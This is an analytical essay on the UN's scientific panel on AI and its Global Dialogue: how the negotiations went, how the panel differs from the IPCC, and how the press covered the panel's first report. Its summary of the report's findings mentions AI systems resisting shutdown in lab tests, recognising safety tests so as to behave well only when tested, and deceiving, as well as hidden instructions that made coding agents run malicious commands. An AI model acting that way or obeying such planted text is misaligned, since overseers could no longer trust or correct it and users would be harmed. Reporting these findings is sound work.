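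The proposal listed scientists as the panel's first audience, governments and other policymakers as its second, and the public as its third. The reports could give the public an impartial source of information, but the proposal mentioned active public outreach only in a footnote, so public awareness was a minor aim. If governments had accepted the plan for a yearly meeting mostly about risk, reporters would have had a better reason to write about AI risk than they get from one meeting on all AI issues.

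The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted on 22 September 2024, promised less than its June draft. That draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), included "annual reports" and an "Annual Global Dialogue." The final text, which appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, dropped the word "annual" from both. Negotiators also changed the panel's "impact and risk assessments" to "impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and agreed that the Dialogue would take place alongside existing UN conferences. The yearly schedule, which matters most for regular attention, returned only when the General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025.

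The Compact's stated purpose for the Panel was to promote scientific understanding, which the United Nations explains as giving international deliberations the best available evidence. Public attention was not an aim here either. It became a clearer aim once the Panel existed. In July 2026 the United Nations said the Panel's assessments and briefs were for "policymakers and the public," but at a UN briefing the same day, Maria Ressa still called governments "our primary audience."

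### How well the climate comparison holds

Critics have mostly asked whether an IPCC for AI could do good science or guide policy. The problems they raise also affect whether it could make news, though some might help it do so.

The most obvious objection to an "IPCC for AI" is that a report on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that nobody still used. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early review of possible global bodies, suggested that the pace of change might call for smaller, less formal panels. The usual reply is to report every year and add shorter updates, but a yearly report leaves little time for governments to negotiate the text. The UN gave up that step, and its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rests on broad agreement among the panel's 40 members. For public attention, the fast pace of change is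 mostly an advantage, because it justifies a yearly report and each one is likely to contain something new.

Companies also hold much of the evidence, since test results for the newest models and data on how people use them are often proprietary. Suleyman and Schmidt replied that companies would be expected to share information with a trusted panel, which could still collect everything public if they refused. Pouget and colleagues proposed intermediaries that would receive confidential data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Both replies depend on companies agreeing to cooperate or being required to by law. Even if companies do cooperate, they can announce striking results months before the Panel's report appears. The Panel might then add authority to a story that reporters have already covered.

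AI risk also lacks a measure like global temperature, which anyone can follow from year to year. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN advisory body, noted in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that an MIT database had grown to 1,600 AI risks. She asked how anyone could tell whether policy was working without comparable figures. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues had wanted their panel to help produce new metrics where none existed. One model Fournier-Tombs described is the UN's system for food crises, which sorts hunger into five levels and can trigger intervention above a threshold. A similar scale could give reporters something to follow, but someone would first have to define the levels for AI, and governments and companies would have reasons to dispute the definitions.

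AI capabilities are easier to measure than risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Such figures make good headlines, but the ability to do longer tasks isn't in itself a harm, and a reader could take it as good news about the technology. An AI panel could still get public attention without a single measure of risk, since the biodiversity panel had none when its estimate that a million species were threatened with extinction made the front pages.

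The hardest objection to answer is that experts disagree about how bad the risks are, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* pointed out that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there was comparatively little research on advanced AI risk. It added that an AI panel chosen from government nominees would lack an established science to protect it from political interests. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which argues that one of the field's largest conferences should build this consensus, notes that AI researchers have had little practice at reaching consensus because little depended on their agreeing.

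A panel can report the disagreement, as the UN Panel's mandate allows, but members who must sign one text may still settle on its most cautious version. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. They expected similar pressure over AI, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

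Disagreement can also attract reporters, as it did with the IPCC's 2013 volume. Reporters could focus on disagreement about AI with more justification, and readers might learn that experts had argued but not what any of them feared. Of all the objections, expert disagreement and the missing measure seem most likely to hurt coverage, because both make it harder to write a clear headline about risk.

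### The report that came out of Bletchley

Britain started a report while the UN was still discussing a panel. On the second day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarizing existing research on the risks and capabilities of these systems. It was meant to inform policy without recommending any, and to complement the work of the UN and others. Its stated aims were to build a shared understanding and inform governments, and did not include drawing public attention.

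The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government. The second, in February 2026, had more than 100 contributing experts and a narrower scope. It left out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the new UN Panel. It still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

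| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Backers | UK government, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations | UN General Assembly |
| Leadership | Bengio, who has final responsibility | Bengio and Ressa, as co-chairs of 40 members |
| Publication | January 2025, February 2026 | July 2026, then May 2027 |
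| Linked meeting | International AI summits | The Dialogue |

Others besides Bengio are involved in both. The computer scientists Teresa Ludermir, who is Brazilian, and Bernhard Schölkopf, who is German, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report and are members of the UN Panel.

### Two reports on one subject

One argument for having both reports is that they gave newspapers two occasions to write about AI risk in 2026, when they came out about five months apart. That is long enough for newspapers to turn to other subjects in between, unlike the two weeks between two of the IPCC's volumes in 2014. The narrower report can also concentrate on dangers that might get a few pages in a UN document that also covers education, culture and agriculture. Its future doesn't depend on the Compact's 2027 review, so one series could continue if the other stopped.

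Pouget and colleagues cite the 2006 Stern Review as a climate precedent for reports strengthening each other. They believe the review gained credibility because the UN used it, and that it made the UN's own reports more credible in turn. This is evidence about credibility with policymakers, not about news coverage.

But an editor may see the second report as a repeat of the first. Both warn of an "evidence dilemma," in which governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late. Both also report that AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable. Because Bengio presents both reports, a reporter who interviewed him in February might need a good reason to interview him again in July.

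The two reports are also more alike than Pouget and colleagues intended. They had imagined a slow UN report that governments helped to write and a fast one by independent scientists, but the UN created a yearly report by independent experts. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might weaken the content on AI risk and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Such a process could also attract less press interest, because nearly 200 governments arguing over a summary would be news.

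The Safety Report probably draws more attention to AI risk than it takes away from the Panel. A February article about AI-assisted cyberattacks adds to coverage of AI risk whether or not it mentions the UN. The Panel may lose some attention, mainly when its findings repeat ones that reporters covered a few months earlier. That could be a bigger problem in 2027, because if the Safety Report appears in February again, the Panel's report will follow only three months later.

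## 2025 to February 2026: the General Assembly's terms and the vote on the members

The Global Digital Compact left open how often the Panel would report, how long the Dialogue would last and whether any decisions would be made there. Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations on these questions in New York from January 2025, and on 26 August the General Assembly adopted the outcome, resolution 79/325, without a vote. The resolution restored the yearly schedule, but over the spring and summer governments had dropped most of the decisions that would have caused disputes for reporters to cover. In February 2026 the United States created such a dispute by forcing a vote on the Panel's members.

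### What the resolution gives reporters

The yearly report is the most important requirement for drawing regular public attention. It must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," so the Panel can describe how criminals use AI but can't call for a law against it. That makes the report harder to cover in the news, because a demand is simpler to write up than a summary of evidence. Bengio defended the rule when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly in June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), he said that a panel that made recommendations would very quickly become politicized. The IPCC works under a similar restriction, and Guterres supplied the alarming phrase in 2021. The AI Panel will also need other people to say what governments should do, or its co-chairs will have to say it in their own names.

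That briefing was the first of the updates that the Panel may give the Assembly up to twice a year. These updates add scheduled events, but the first gave reporters very little to cover. It took place twelve days before the report came out, so the co-chairs mostly described how the members had worked. Poland and Latvia asked which risks were most urgent. Bengio referred them to the report, but added his own view that people underestimate how far the technology could still advance. India's representative asked that risks not become the "sole focus" of the Panel's work.

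Thematic briefs are the only part of the schedule that could be used to respond to a sudden AI accident, but they have no set dates, so editors can't plan for them. Oweke notes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report.

The Dialogue's terms are less helpful. The program has to fit ministers' speeches, the Panel's presentation and several thematic discussions into two days at most, so a newspaper that sends a reporter can expect one or two stories. The two co-chairs, diplomats from a developed and a developing country, then write a summary. Governments don't have to accept its wording, which protects the Dialogue from a public failure like the one in Antalya but also removes the suspense of talks that run into the night.

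Governments chose to hold the Global Dialogue alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026 and a forum on science, technology and innovation in New York in 2027. This saves money, and some specialist reporters will already be there. But both events are about using technology for development, so a reporter at AI for Good can easily end up writing about a medical robot instead of AI risk.

Of the General Assembly's terms, the exclusion of military AI may reduce coverage of AI risk the most, because autonomous weapons are probably the AI danger that needs the least explaining. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, many of the presidents and ministers who spoke talked about war, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that operate without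 human control. Governments discuss such weapons in other UN forums. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that a General Assembly committee approved two resolutions on military AI that November, with the United States and Russia opposed. A vote like that would have been good material for the Dialogue. But countries that guard their weapons programs might never have agreed to a panel that could examine them, and the Panel can still write about criminals who use AI for cyberattacks.

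### What governments removed from the drafts

Earlier drafts of the resolution planned a Dialogue that would have drawn more news coverage. The first full draft, dated 19 March 2025, invited heads of state and government, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy. That draft also set the first Dialogue for New York in September, when world leaders already come to the UN. The final text provided for a "high-level governmental segment," where ministers can represent their governments, and moved the first full meeting to Geneva the following July.

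The next draft, dated 15 May, proposed a new body called the Plenary on AI. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes it as a branch of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year, discussed the Panel's work and helped choose the committee that picked the Panel's members. The next revision, three weeks later, removed the Plenary. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists other changes in that revision, including the addition of the word "non-prescriptive."

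The longest argument seems to have been over what governments would have to agree on by 2027. The table shows how the answer changed.

| Text | What governments would produce |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt |
| 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact |
| 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
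| 17 July | A declaration that governments negotiate as an input to the review |
| 26 August (adopted) | "Common understandings" that the Dialogue's co-chairs seek through consultations |

A resolution or declaration has to be negotiated, which gives reporters leaked drafts, disputed phrases and perhaps a vote to cover. Consultations on common understandings could produce some of this, but they could also end in general statements that nobody opposes. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) says the planned resolution on AI governance "proved to be a contentious point" and calls the last change to the clause about it the most significant difference between the July draft and the adopted text.

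The talks also ended less smoothly than the adoption without a vote suggests. On 17 July, the diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain sent out what they called the final draft. The United Nations' *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025) gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object under a "silence procedure," in which a text goes forward if nobody objects. Presumably at least one government did object, because the wording changed again and adoption took more than five weeks.

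Some of the changes made the Panel stronger. The UN General Assembly's draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and allowed one update a year. The 24 June draft made disclosure compulsory and allowed two updates a year. It also restored the alternation between Geneva and New York. The negotiators wanted a text that nearly 200 governments could accept, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the outcome as a "minimum common denominator." A stronger text might well have led to a vote in August, or to no Panel at all.

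### How the Panel differs from the IPCC

AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* notes that both critics and supporters have called the Panel an "IPCC for AI." The Panel's task is similar to the IPCC's, but their procedures have little in common. Most of the differences listed in the table come from Oweke's comparison.

| | AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | One year | Six to seven years, with special reports in between |
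| Who approves the text | The 40 members | Governments, which approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Role of governments | Nominate candidates, appoint the members and comment at Assembly briefings | Help to set the questions, review drafts and approve summaries |
| Authorship | The 40 members, who may consult outside experts informally | Volunteer scientists, with new author teams for each report |
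| Rules of procedure | The Panel writes its own | A plenary of all member governments sets them |
| Link to a negotiating conference | Presents its report at the Dialogue, which adopts no binding decisions | Supplies evidence to the COPs, where governments negotiate |

Governments argued hard over their own role. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls that his side wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The drafts reflect some of this dispute. Under the June draft, the secretary-general had to give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July omitted this requirement, but the adopted resolution restored it.

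The two sides could not agree on detailed rules either, so they left them to the Panel. Before the first report, its members had to decide what would happen if one of them rejected a finding. Bengio told the Assembly that each member read the whole text at the end and could either sign off or have a disagreement stated in the report. No member could veto the majority's view, and none dissented. A signed dissent by one of the 40 members would have been unusual in a UN report and easy for journalists to cover. The procedure allows for such a dissent in every yearly report.

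### Speed or bargaining

The first reason to give governments no say over the text is speed. The members released a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment. The IPCC can't work that fast, partly because governments review its drafts, and Oweke thinks approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Nearly 200 delegations would probably struggle to approve a new summary on AI every spring. If they fell behind even once, the Dialogue would have no report to discuss and the calendar would lose its main date.

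The Panel's independence from governments should also let it write more plainly. The American government has dismissed existential risk from AI as an ideological fixation. Under the IPCC's procedure, its delegates could have contested every sentence about loss of human control, and other governments would have had wording of their own to defend. The Panel can publish findings on such risks in language that newspapers can use.

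Removing governments took away only one of the pressures toward cautious wording, because 40 experts also have to agree. Ressa, a co-chair, told the Assembly that a group like this builds "toward the center," and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling."

The argument for government approval is that governments take findings more seriously when they have bargained over them. A minister can dismiss the AI Panel's report as the opinion of 40 people, but would find it harder to dismiss a summary that the country's own delegates had approved. In May 2025, during the negotiations, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* that governments approve the Panel's findings, by a two-thirds majority if they could not agree, so that they would feel some political commitment to them. A vote would have prevented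 some delays, since one or two governments could not have held up the text. Oweke also warns that complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers.

Private bargaining also gets into the news. In October 2021, shortly before the Glasgow COP, the BBC reported on leaked comments in which Saudi Arabia, Australia and other governments had asked IPCC authors to play down the need to move quickly away from fossil fuels. Those comments existed because governments had a formal right to comment on the drafts. If a government or company privately pressures a member of the AI Panel, there may be no document to leak.

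But approval commits governments less than its defenders hope. American delegates helped to approve IPCC summaries for three decades, and their government still decided to leave. Approval also does not seem to produce much coverage by itself, since IPCC releases had less effect than COPs in the German data. For regular attention, a yearly report is probably worth more than a government-approved one that takes six years.

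The stronger complaint is about the Dialogue. Governments could have left the report to the scientists and still negotiated over how to respond to it, roughly as they would have under the drafts of May and June. That would have kept the scientists independent while giving reporters a dispute to cover. Instead, governments gave up negotiating over both the report and the response, and they had a good scientific reason only for the first.

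### A launch in the UN's busiest week

The Dialogue had its ceremonial launch on 25 September 2025, in the week when heads of state and government gather in New York for the General Assembly. UNifeed's *UNGA80 / AI Governance Global Dialogue* (2025) shows Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and Costa Rica's foreign minister speaking there. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, Guterres called the Panel the world's "early-warning system" and opened applications for membership. The Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu told the meeting that AI was "the biggest threat that humanity has faced."

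So the launch had leaders, a date known in advance and a warning that fit a headline. Leaders' week also brings many reporters to the UN, but it gives them much else to cover. President Trump had addressed the Assembly two days earlier, and Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* notes that his speech, a broken elevator and a teleprompter got much of that week's media attention.

The United States stated its position on AI in the Security Council debate the day before the launch. Bengio told the Council by video that scientists still did not know how to design AI systems that would not harm people. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." He also included "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological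 fixations he considered dangers to progress. No American official attended the launch the next day, according to CSIS, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

American reporters built their stories around US opposition. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* opened with the United States clashing with world leaders and turned to the Dialogue only later. It quoted Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, who called it "a misrepresentation" to suggest the UN was getting into regulation. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025) covered the launch as part of a story about other countries making rules "with or without the U.S."

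Coverage of the quarrel did include some news of AI risk. Readers who got to the middle of the NBC story found Acemoglu's warning and Trump's remark to the Assembly that AI could be "one of the great things ever" but "also can be dangerous." But NBC left out Kratsios's remarks on existential risks, the one point on which he disagreed with Bengio about the danger itself and not just about who should govern AI.

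### Forty members and a recorded vote

Applications closed at the end of October. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. Under the resolution, he could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same employer, and no UN staff. He also had to balance regions and genders and take account of countries at different levels of technological development. The people named in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

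The spread of members across countries helps with publicity, though its designers may not have had this in mind. A national newspaper is more likely to cover a UN panel when someone from its own country sits on it, and to call that person when the report comes out. In Turkey, Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* gave the national member the same prominence in the headline as the American vote. The IPCC has far more authors, but most of them are on lists too long for a foreign desk to read.

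The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote. On 12 February, it filled two places on a UN inspection body that way, appointing an American to one of them, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (United Nations, 2026). She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members, which she called non-transparent.

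The Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

This was a change from August, when the United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass. It had been willing to vote alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting the United States called a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote no. Its delegates presumably disliked the AI text as well, since the White House had criticized international AI governance in its AI Action Plan a month before. Whatever its reason for waiting, the February vote made a much clearer story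 because there was a vote count and a losing side.

The replies were mild. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote on "such an important matter," and Mexico said much the same. Spain's representative quoted his prime minister's line that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." China wanted the Panel to concentrate on building countries' technical capacity. The United Kingdom gave perhaps the most practical advice, urging the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. No speaker in the UN's summary answered the United States by describing a danger from AI that required the Panel.

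Ukraine's objection was narrower. Its representative supported the Panel, and Ukraine had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but he had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. He said that, according to the information available, Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The Associated Press described Neznamov as an expert in AI regulation, ethics and governance. Yeni Şafak attributed Ukraine's abstention simply to the war with Russia. Members' interests became a bigger subject later in the year.

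### Does American opposition help or hurt coverage?

American opposition could reduce coverage or increase it. It could reduce attention by removing a main actor, because most leading AI companies are American and a UN meeting can do little about them without their government. CSIS argued in 2025 that Washington's position "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance." Editors may reach the same conclusion, especially in the United States. American broadcast networks barely covered COP30, from which Washington also stayed away, which suggests they might give the Dialogue little coverage too. But opposition also creates open disagreement between leaders, which is one of the five conditions for coverage, and governments had removed most other causes of disagreement from the process.

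The reporting on the February vote supports the idea that conflict draws attention, at least on the day. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) added "over US objections" in its headline and ended its first sentence with the United States "strongly objecting." Newspapers and websites around the world use the agency's stories, so its angle spread widely. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* also put the conflict in its headline. The Inquirer, a newspaper in Ressa's home country, the Philippines, ran the same story but left the American objection out of the headline.

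However, AFP's *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025) covered the August resolution even though it had passed without a dispute. To measure how much coverage the American vote added, someone would have to count articles from both dates. Even that count would be hard to interpret, because in February there were also 40 names to report, including a Nobel laureate, and a summit on AI in New Delhi was about to begin.

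AFP's August story mentioned the "potential risks" of AI in its first sentence. The Associated Press story in February mentioned "impacts and risks" in its first sentence, but none of its thirteen paragraphs explained what the risks were. Three paragraphs covered the American objection, and others covered the vote and the members' nationalities. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, came closest to naming a specific danger when she spoke of authoritarian regimes that wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies." A reader would have learned that the UN had a panel on AI and that the United States objected to it, but little about why anyone might want one.

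One story from one agency is weak evidence, but it fits the German finding that extra coverage during a COP is almost entirely about the COP. The NBC story in September covered both the conflict and a warning about AI, probably because an economist had said something frightening from the podium, whereas the diplomats in February were discussing an appointment. American opposition can bring reporters to a UN meeting, but for them to cover AI risk, someone there still has to talk about it in words they can use.

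Eight days after the vote, Kratsios restated the American position at the New Delhi summit. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), noting that the administration had said this many times. AFP still made it the headline of *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Leaders at the summit were about to issue a joint statement, so his remark bore on something governments were deciding that day. The Dialogue gives governments no such statement to refuse, apart from the common understandings in 2027.

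If the United States stays away, it will probably attract less coverage than if it votes no, because a speech or a vote gives reporters something to quote, while an absence is news once at most. The American government has also started to describe its position in less dramatic terms. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but open to closer cooperation on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Such quiet indifference could be worse publicity for the UN bodies than another "totally reject," because the main actor would be absent and reporters would have no dispute to cover.

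## March to July 2026: the first report and its press launch

The Panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, less than three weeks after the Assembly appointed them, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Several news outlets led with the possibility that AI could cause catastrophic harm, although that subject takes up only about a tenth of the report. Their wording came mostly from a quotation in the press release. At the launch, reporters mainly asked what governments should do, and the co-chairs declined to say.

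### Six weeks of writing

The members had four months between their first meeting and the release, and according to Maria Ressa they wrote the report in about a month and a half. Its figures run up to May. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* gives its length as 59 pages, including nine pages of references.

Yoshua Bengio explained the panel's procedure to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts. The members split into seven working groups, which covered the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. They ranked the subjects to choose a group, but any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. In April they met in Madrid for three days and discussed the report's structure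 and scope. A smaller editorial group then met every week to make urgent decisions. The panel did the rest of its work in more than 60 online meetings.

The haste led to some small errors. The executive summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives the earlier year as 1940 and says the figure is for the United States only. Such errors don't affect the main findings, but a government could use them to try to discredit the report.

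### What 40 people could agree on

Ressa told reporters that she called the report the floor of the members' concern because it contained the minimum on which everyone agreed. The most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. A disclaimer in the report describes a slightly looser consensus, in which members affirm their "broad" agreement but don't have to endorse every point.

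The text looks like a compromise. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes," but its main chapters never discuss human extinction. Ressa, speaking only for herself in the press release, said that the risks "to our species" were too high. The members were also cautious about biological weapons, writing that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use them but that the extent of the danger is still poorly understood. The ban on military subjects narrowed this part further by excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain.

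A group that seeks middle ground loses its most optimistic claims as well as its strongest warnings, but Ressa's image of a floor assumes that bargaining only weakened the warnings. A member less worried about AI than she is might call the result a fair average. Without the earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell which sentences started out stronger. The agreement clearly helped news coverage because reporters could attribute a warning to a UN panel of 40 experts from 37 countries, and not just to Bengio, who had been giving similar warnings for years.

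### The findings on risk

The most serious warnings in the United Nations report concern AI agents, systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision. The length of certain software tasks that the best agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to one study the Panel cites. To avoid being shut down, AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions. Leading models also increasingly recognize safety tests, so they could behave well only while being tested. The Panel concluded that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It added that AI reportedly writes 75 percent of developers' new code, and that some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress and make loss of control more likely.

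The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents have to reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in a year. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for flaws, they fixed 423 security problems in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Those fixes help Firefox users, but attackers could also use such models to find flaws. AI agents can be targets as well. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

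Other findings concern harm already happening. In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes. In experiments, training a language model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and false claims worked as well as true ones. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 percent relative to others, while Danish studies found almost no effect.

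On any reasonable count, the report is mostly about subjects other than catastrophic risk. The executive summary and main text fill 39 pages. Loss of control, deception by AI systems, large-scale cyberattacks and biological misuse take up roughly four or five of them, or a little over a tenth. Including everything on the weakness of safety testing might bring the total to seven. Development and unequal access to AI get eight or nine pages, and human rights, information and children get seven or eight. The economy gets about three. The remaining 15 or so describe how AI works, what it can do, and how people measure and govern it.

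### The launch in New York

The press conference began at 11 a.m. in New York on 1 July. António Guterres first welcomed a change to the UN's budget rules, which the Assembly had adopted the day before, and then turned to AI. According to the official text, the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments "Do not wait," but he did not say what they should do. Guterres, the only speaker free to make demands, left before the questions out of respect for the Panel's independence.

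The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, both joined by video. Ressa, who has run newsrooms, gave reporters "3 headlines," according to the United Nations transcript: the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed. For the first, she said that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. For the second, she said that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. She gave no figure for the third, the one closest to AI risk, and cited only the laboratory cases of deception and resistance to shutdown.

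Ten reporters asked questions.

| Outlet | Question |
|---|---|
| ANSA (Italy) | What commitment will the co-chairs push for in Geneva? |
| Al Jazeera English | Why did the Panel not recommend that an international body check new models before release? |
| Canadian Broadcasting | What happens if governments and companies ignore the Panel? |
| Rudaw (Iraqi Kurdistan) | What is the greatest threat AI poses to journalism? |
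| South African Broadcasting | How urgent is this, and what pressure should policymakers face? |
| IPS | Why does the Global South use AI less? |
| AFP | Does the refusal to make recommendations limit the Panel? |
| Economic Times (India) | How does India compare in infrastructure and talent? |
| Reuters | Are the IMF and World Bank too quiet about the gap between countries? |
| Rappler (Philippines) | What would fill the gaps in the evidence and improve policy? |

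Six of the ten, the reporters from ANSA, Al Jazeera, Canadian Broadcasting, South African Broadcasting, AFP and Rappler, asked in various ways what anyone should do. Nobody asked how people might lose control of an AI system. Bengio raised it himself when answering the South African question. He said AI systems could design better AI systems, which could in turn design even better ones, and that some people in the companies thought this might be 18 months to two years away. He was agnostic about the date but warned that it could happen and that "we're not ready."

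### Findings without demands

The co-chairs repeatedly told reporters that the Panel supplied facts and left policy to governments. Ressa gave this answer to the first reporter, and Bengio told the second, "Same answer as we gave just before." Ressa admitted that it might sound like "a cop-out," but said that leaving policy to governments made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Bengio added that recommendations would politicize the Panel's work, an argument he had made to the Assembly in June.

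AFP's reporter pressed the point, saying that the IPCC had spent its early years describing climate science, that this "didn't work," and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change. She asked whether the Panel should at least name the directions that could end in disaster for humanity. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep facts and preferences apart. He added that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues argue about policy elsewhere, in their own names.

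The reply is persuasive as a defense of the science. The United States had already voted against the Panel, and a call for international licensing of AI models, for example, would have given other governments a reason to reject the findings along with the advice. The 40 members would also have found it harder to agree. The reply is weaker as a plan for getting attention, because reporters who wanted a demand had to wait for the Dialogue, which was not set up to make one. Ressa told Al Jazeera's reporter that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva," but the Dialogue can't adopt binding decisions.

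The IPCC partly avoids this problem with conditional findings. Its 2018 report stated how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 degrees. Newspapers could treat this finding as a recommendation, though it wasn't one, because governments had already adopted the temperature goal. Governments have no comparable goal for AI, so the Panel can't calculate what meeting one would take.

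The line between findings and advice was also less strict than the co-chairs suggested. The report states that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems. It identifies the most urgent change in governance as a shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it, which Ressa called the report's "strongest directional claim." When Rappler's reporter asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio joked that he was being asked for a recommendation, then argued for more independent research. The Panel had material for a headline about what should change, but its co-chairs introduced most of it late, after several refusals.

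### How the press covered it

The first stories appeared before the press conference. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) was published on the technology site Engadget about three hours before it started. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, ran in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune about half an hour before. The co-chairs' refusals therefore came too late to explain these headlines, which the press release probably explains.

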